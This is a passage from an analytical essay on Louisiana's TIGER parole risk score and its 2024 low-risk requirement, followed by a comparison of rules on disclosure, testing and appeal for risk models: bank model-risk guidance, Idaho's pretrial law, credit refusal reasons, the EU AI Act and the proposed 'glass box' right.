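| Low-risk rating | Needed only for parole by two votes | Needed for parole |
| Time without a major disciplinary offence | 12 months, for parole by two votes | 36 months |

The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the other conditions. A prisoner must complete 100 hours of pre-release programmes if the prison offers them, finish any drug treatment he needs, and either complete a literacy course, basic education or job training, or earn a high school equivalency certificate. These conditions all reward effort in prison, but a prisoner must meet every condition, so a moderate rating makes him ineligible even if he has met the rest.

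The law requires a low rating from "a validated risk assessment instrument approved by the secretary" of the corrections department. It does not name TIGER, so the secretary could change who qualifies for parole by approving a different tool, without a vote in the legislature. The law also does not define "validated".

### What TIGER counts and how accurate it is

ProPublica lists some of TIGER's factors: the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions, and earlier parole revocations. Most are fixed by the time someone reaches prison. The score leaves out what prisoners do there to rehabilitate themselves.

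Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objects to several of these factors. She says that counting past employment suggests poor people should be less eligible for parole than richer ones. Counting drug convictions hurts black prisoners more, because black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate but police arrest black people for it more often. These factors may still help predict who returns to prison, which was reason enough to use them to decide who needed counselling but is a much weaker reason to use them to decide who may ask for release.

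Someone with a string of drug convictions and a failed parole can easily get a worse TIGER score than someone who has killed. Andrew Hundley received a life sentence for a second-degree murder he committed at 15, and his low score helped him win parole in 2016. Nordyke said that none of the second-degree murderers in the developers' 15 years of records had returned to prison after release. Officials had probably chosen carefully whom to release, so the finding may not apply to everyone convicted of murder.

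LSU claims that TIGER is right at least 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, dismissed 62% as "about a coin flip". A better baseline is a rule that predicts nobody will return, which would be right 58% of the time, since LSU puts the share who return within five years at 42%. The old form was only 4 percentage points more accurate than that rule, and TIGER appears to be at least 22 points more accurate.

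The 80% figure comes from LSU, the university that built the tool. LSU says its researchers test newer versions, which use logistic regression and make separate predictions for men and women, with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the records into ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. This guards against overfitting, but every test uses records from the same source, so it cannot show how well the score works on prisoners released under different laws or in a different decade.

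Even if the 80% accuracy figure is right, TIGER would misclassify many people. Suppose 420 of 1,000 prisoners would return to prison, and TIGER is right about 80% of them and 80% of the rest. It would rate 452 people as moderate or high risk, and 116 of those, about one in four, would not have returned. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because an overall accuracy figure does not show how many people were rated too high and how many too low.

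### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing, set for September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him in New Orleans. ProPublica and the news site Verite News reported his case in April 2025.

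Alexander was 70 and nearly blind, and he used a wheelchair. Decades earlier he had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations weigh heavily in a TIGER score. He had left school in the fourth grade and could not read or write, so he answered the reporters' questions by dictating to another prisoner. He said that prisoners had "no idea" how officials came up with the scores, and that he had been told "there is nothing I can do to change it".

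Alexander's old parole violation was real, and nothing in his account suggests that a clerk entered a wrong fact. In Glenn Rodríguez's case, by contrast, prison staff agreed that one answer on the COMPAS form should change. Alexander objects that the law lets the violation outweigh everything since, and a published points table would only have shown him how much more the violation counted.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and had lost parole twice. The prison had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. ProPublica attributes his moderate rating partly to those write-ups. If that is right, misconduct in prison can raise a TIGER score even though good conduct does not lower it.

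The warden came to Allen's hearing and praised his work on his addictions. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not broken the terms of his parole.

Many people with a moderate rating never reoffend, so one success does not prove that the rating was wrong. Allen's hearing shows how the board used its discretion. The members could act on information that was not in the score, from someone who had watched Allen for years. Some members, though, had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating even before the law required it. Under the 2024 law, Allen would not have had a hearing.

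### The state's defence and the fall in releases

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, defended it as a way to make the system more efficient, telling a committee that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The parole board's figures do not support him, since the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that the changes would "enhance public safety". Rhett Covington, a corrections official quoted by LSU, made a better argument for the score itself when he said that before TIGER his staff had relied on experience "and the biases that came along with that". His argument is a good reason to give officials a score, but not to stop them from disagreeing with it.

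Louisiana is the only state that uses risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole, according to seven experts ProPublica consulted. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' ratings. That count excludes prisoners who did not apply because of the rule.

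ProPublica later compared Landry's first two years in office with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

TIGER cannot account for all of this. The new rules were in force for only part of the later period, and they also tightened the disciplinary requirement. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, pointed out that after the 2017 laws led to a surge of releases, the remaining prisoners included more people convicted of violent and sexual crimes. The people who now get a hearing on the ordinary route have already been rated low risk, so the lower success rate has other causes too. Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members, and one vote against release is enough to block it. In July 2025 a single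 vote blocked the release of Tyrone Charles, who was 53 and had been in prison since 1995 for an armed robbery.

The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts that the parole changes will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More for Years*). The governor's office dismissed such concerns. By the start of 2026 the population had grown by about 1,700, from roughly 28,000, but there was too little data to show a trend.

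The law may also conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so a score that a prisoner cannot improve appears to lengthen the sentence of anyone it excludes. The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed and that the board might have refused these people anyway. Allen's release supports Starr's argument because it shows that prisoners with a moderate rating used to have a real chance of parole.

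The Louisiana Legislature amended its parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, twice in 2025 and kept the low-risk condition. A law on people sentenced as juveniles, which took effect in August 2026, also treats a low rating as an existing requirement for their parole, according to the legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026).

### Checking, overriding and changing the score

| | PATTERN | TIGER |
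|---|---|---|
| Can the prisoner recompute it? | Yes, with the published points and his record | Not from a list of factors |
| Can anyone override it? | A warden can approve an exception for someone rated medium or high | The board can refuse someone rated low, but cannot parole someone rated moderate or high |
| Can good conduct improve it? | Yes, through items such as misconduct and programmes | Apparently not |

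Louisiana's parole board can no longer release a prisoner whose rating it thinks is wrong. Keith Jones, a former member, asked of the new arrangement, "Why have a parole board?" The board still has plenty of discretion to keep people in prison, however. The 2024 law lets it cancel a grant of parole for any reason until the prisoner has actually left, and states that nobody acquires a right to release from the board's first decision.

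The rights to challenge a decision are just as unequal. If the board fails to give proper notice of a hearing, prosecutors and the victim's representative can appeal, and the appeal suspends the prisoner's release. Prosecutors may also review the prisoner's risk score before the hearing. The statute contains no procedure for a prisoner to dispute his rating, and Louisiana law gives prisoners almost no right to appeal the board's decisions.

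Publishing TIGER's points would still be worthwhile, because independent researchers could test the claim of 80% accuracy, and a prisoner whose form listed a parole violation that never happened could show how the mistake had affected his score. Neither would help him get a hearing unless an official had to correct the form and the board had to accept the correction. Even that would not be enough for someone like Alexander, whose form seems to be accurate. He would need a score that took account of the past ten years, or a board that was free to disagree with the score.

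The rating often delays release without preventing it. Many prisoners who cannot apply for parole still earn time off their sentences for good behaviour, and the law requires the state to release them on the earlier date this gives them. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board began in 2025 to review people in this position whose risk scores had kept them from a parole hearing. It checks whether they need particular conditions of supervision after release, which is close to what Nordyke says TIGER was for.

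## Rules on disclosure, testing and appeal, 2011 to 2026

A Louisiana prisoner who thinks his TIGER rating is wrong has no procedure for disputing it. Other rules let someone question a risk score, though not always the person scored. American regulators have told banks to have independent staff test their models. Idaho gave defendants, prosecutors and the public access to the scores that courts use before trial. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the European Union's AI Act requires testing, explanation and human oversight. Garrett and Rudin propose a stronger right that would keep most black box models out of criminal cases.

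### Independent testing in banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should check their models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, defines model risk as the harm that could follow from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. The model may contain errors, or someone may use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

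The main safeguard is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. They need competence, a motive to look for faults, and enough influence to make others act. At Moody's, an analyst in New York was competent enough to find the coding error in the CPDO model, but the committee that controlled the ratings had reasons to keep quiet. The bank modellers who criticised the Gaussian copula to MacKenzie and Spears understood its faults but could not get others in the market to stop using it.

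The guidance asks reviewers first to examine the model's design and data, and to change inputs slightly to see whether the result changes sharply. Under this test, a COMPAS score that fell from 8 to 1 when one answer changed would have needed an explanation. Once the model is in use, staff check its inputs and code, compare its results with those of another model, and track overrides. Frequent overrides, like those Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings, suggest that the model needs revising.

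Finally, staff back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Back-testing is slow to expose errors about rare events. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unrelated loans a 1% chance of default within a year, when the true chance is 2%. The bank should expect two defaults instead of one. But even if the model were right, two or more loans would default in about one year out of four, so a single year's result is weak evidence either way.

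A bank still has to test a model when the vendor withholds its code. It should ask for evidence of how the vendor built and tested the model, and rely more on changing inputs and comparing results. Glenn Rodríguez used an informal version of changing inputs on COMPAS, and the investment bank that exposed the error at Moody's compared results. A prison department that buys a secret score could use both methods far more easily than a prisoner can.

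The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Neither the bankers who profited from generous CDO ratings nor the defence lawyer whose client San Francisco released by mistake had much reason to complain.

Testing a random sample protects an institution better than it protects any one person. Suppose 60 of 1,000 risk forms contain a mistake and an auditor checks 50 forms at random. She has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but a particular defendant's form has only a 5% chance of being checked.

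The guidance applied to banks, so Moody's and S&P did not have to follow it. If it had existed in 2006, it might still have helped banks that relied on the agencies' CDO ratings, because it covers data and models from outside suppliers.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

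| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, bad decisions or a damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks concerned | All, with simpler checks for smaller ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and materiality warrant |
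| Overrides | Banks should track and analyse them | No instruction |
| Control of computer code | Banks should check the code and log every change | No instruction |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

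The narrower definition of model risk matters to borrowers. When a model wrongly rejects a reliable applicant, the bank loses some interest, but the applicant may miss out on a house. A bank could count the applicant's loss as an adverse consequence under the 2011 definition, but under the new one the loss matters only if it costs the bank money, for instance through a lawsuit.

The new text also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A points score that an analyst derived from data should still count as a model, though a bank might argue that adding up points is only arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative AI, and the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use it.

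According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, called the changes "necessary, practical and actionable". There is a reasonable case for exempting a small bank with a few simple models from an annual review. It is harder to see why regulators should stop advising large banks to log changes to their code, since logging takes little effort and helps guard against the kind of error Moody's made.

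### Idaho's law on pretrial scores

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk scores, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The bill's sponsor drew on suggestions from Rebecca Wexler, the lawyer who had publicised Glenn Rodríguez's case. The sponsor wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that his original bill would have barred courts from using a tool until it was shown to be free of bias against protected groups. The bill would also have abolished trade-secret protection for these tools and opened their source code to the public.

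The law that took effect on 1 July 2019 is narrower. It contains no test for bias and does not mention source code by name. The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* has three main provisions:

- Anyone may inspect, audit and test the documents, data and records that the builder used to create or validate the tool, along with records of how courts use it.
- If a court has considered the score, or an expert witness has relied on it, either side in the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
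- Neither the builder nor the user may cite a trade secret to block a demand for the builder's documents and the other public records in a criminal or civil case.

The last provision stops a company from using a trade secret to resist disclosure in a lawsuit. It does not explicitly abolish trade secrets, but the practical effect may be similar, because a company would struggle to keep a formula confidential if anyone may inspect the papers behind it.

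For a defendant awaiting trial, this is a great improvement on *Flores v. Stanford*, in which the prisoners took three and a half years to get one expert access to COMPAS. But it would not have helped those prisoners or Glenn Rodríguez, because the law covers only scores that inform decisions on bail or conditions of release. A parole board in Idaho could still use a secret score.

Idaho's law would also have added little in Lamonte Mims's case. The San Francisco prosecutor already had the published points and the rap sheet but did not compare them with the form. Idaho gives each side a right to review the calculation but does not require anyone to do so before the hearing. Read literally, the right begins only once a court "has considered" the score, which could be after the judge has released the defendant. The law sets no procedure for correcting a score, so a lawyer who finds a mistake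 still has to persuade the judge.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she may ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

A lender with a points score can find the reasons for its decision by seeing where the applicant lost the most points. Suppose she gets 15 of 40 points for payment history, 25 of 30 for level of debt and 18 of 20 for income. She lost the most points, 25, on payment history, so that is the first reason. If she has never missed a payment, she knows that something is wrong with her record.

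A duty to give reasons is unusually good at exposing a serious input error, because the notice goes to the person who knows the facts and wants the mistake corrected. It works less well with a black-box model, because a misleading post-hoc explanation could lead the applicant to spend months correcting something that hardly mattered. The applicant also cannot tell from the reasons whether the model gives too much weight to payment history in general.

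### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes assessing whether someone will reoffend and scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk uses. Developers must document such systems and test their accuracy. Organisations that use them must appoint competent overseers who can disregard or override a result. Louisiana's rule that the parole board cannot release anyone with a moderate rating would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

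The Act sets a weaker requirement for interpretability. Garrett and Rudin quote a draft under which "users should be able to interpret the system output and use it appropriately". "Users" here means the police forces and other bodies that run a system, not the people it scores. Northpointe claims that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic, so a developer could satisfy a duty like this and still withhold the formula from prisoners.

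The person affected has a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Rodríguez had already received something similar when the parole board told him that his high score for prison misconduct was a significant concern. He needed to know how much question 19 had contributed to that score, and it is unclear whether the required explanation would include this. Garrett and Rudin hoped that the detailed rules would require disclosure of the factors behind each result and not accept a post-hoc explanation.

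The Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Most of the scores in these cases use criminal records and leave the decision to an official, so the ban probably would not cover them.

Most of this protection is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, according to The National Law Review.

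### The proposed right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin argue that American criminal defendants deserve more protection than consumers. They call an interpretable model a "glass box" and want legislation to require one for most police uses of AI that could help convict someone. Courts would presume against a black box, and the government would need something like a compelling reason to overcome that presumption.

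Garrett and Rudin allow two exceptions. National security might justify keeping part of a model from the public, though independent researchers should still examine it and defence lawyers would still need a glass box. If the government showed that a new black box performed much better than any interpretable model, a court could also accept post-hoc explanations, which Garrett and Rudin otherwise reject in criminal cases.

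Their argument rests on four bodies of law:

| Legal basis | What a defendant should get | Problem with a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Evidence held by the government that helps the defence or discredits a witness | Prosecutors cannot hand over the reasons for a result that nobody can trace |
| Sixth Amendment | A chance to cross-examine witnesses, and an effective lawyer | An expert cannot say which facts produced the result |
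| Equal protection | Protection from deliberate racial discrimination | The government can plausibly deny that race played a part |
| Rules on expert evidence | Proof that a method is reliable and worked properly in this case | Good average accuracy does not show that one result is right |

After New Jersey's supreme court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to release its source code, outside experts found significant errors. In 2015 a New York judge refused to admit results from the medical examiner's DNA program, which defence experts could not use to test their own theories of the case. The prosecution had wanted to tell jurors that one DNA mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it included the defendant's DNA.

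But these cases concern evidence for use at trial, where the Constitution gives defendants the most protection. Garrett and Rudin concede that due process requires less in bail and sentencing decisions. It may require even less in parole decisions, since Massachusetts's highest court has held that prisoners there have no federal right to due process when they apply for parole. The constitutional argument is therefore weakest for the scores that affected Rodríguez and Loomis. For those scores, Garrett and Rudin rely more on their claim that secrecy does not improve accuracy. That claim is a better reason to pass a law than to find a constitutional violation.

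The proposal is difficult to apply to facial recognition. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), which summarizes the proposal, notes that ten states had restricted the technology by 2024 but none required an interpretable version. The best methods for images are neural networks, and even those that compare parts of pictures, like the bird classifier, are only partly interpretable. A court would have to decide how much of the calculation a defendant must be able to follow. A strict standard might amount to a ban, and Garrett and Rudin say it is appropriate to stop using facial recognition until a glass box version exists.

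Garrett and Rudin also overstate what interpretability would have achieved in federal prisons. They say a glass box requirement could have prevented the "string of mishaps" with PATTERN, the federal risk score. But PATTERN's points were already public, and the errors emerged only when consultants examined the developers' files. A right to a glass box needs independent testing alongside it, which Garrett and Rudin also call for.

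*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* responds to an earlier argument for simple public models. It accepts that transparency is important but points out that risk scores only inform decisions, and that no formula exists for the rest. New York's parole board, for example, often refuses to release people with low scores. With the full COMPAS formula, those prisoners would understand only the part of the decision that went in their favour.

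The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill in Congress, proposed to stop companies from citing trade secrets to withhold algorithms in criminal cases and to have a federal agency test the algorithms. Congress had not passed it when Garrett and Rudin wrote in 2024.

### Which mistakes each rule would catch

The table assumes that each rule applied in full to the decisions it covers.

| Rule | Wrong answer on a form | Coding mistake | Bad forecast | Misleading public reading |
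|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing (2011 bank guidance) | Only if the form is in the sample | Probably | Often, but slowly for rare events | No, it covers banks |
| Disclosure (Idaho) | Yes, if either side checks | Possibly, if outsiders study the builder's files | Possibly, if outsiders test the score | No, it covers pretrial scores |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Yes, if the answer affects a stated reason | Rarely | No | No, it covers credit |
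| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Possibly, through an explanation | Probably, through testing | Partly, through testing and monitoring | No, it is not a listed high-risk use |
| Glass box (proposed) | Yes, if someone compares the form with the record | Only if the mistake is visible in the model | Possibly, if an expert studies the model | No, it covers criminal cases |

Rules that give information to the person affected work best against wrong answers, and testing by independent experts against faulty code. Neither would reliably have prevented the mortgage losses. A validator in 2006 could have objected that the data contained no deep national fall in house prices. Had the 2011 guidance applied then, the bank should have told its senior managers about this gap, but they could still have decided to keep buying.

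Air-quality readings on phones fall outside all five rules. The nearest protection in the United States is the general law against unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that law and has applied it in guidance to companies that use AI. An app that knowingly presented an old measurement as current might break the law, but an honest mistake in an estimate would be much harder to challenge under it. None of these rules requires Google to show the source and time beside the number.
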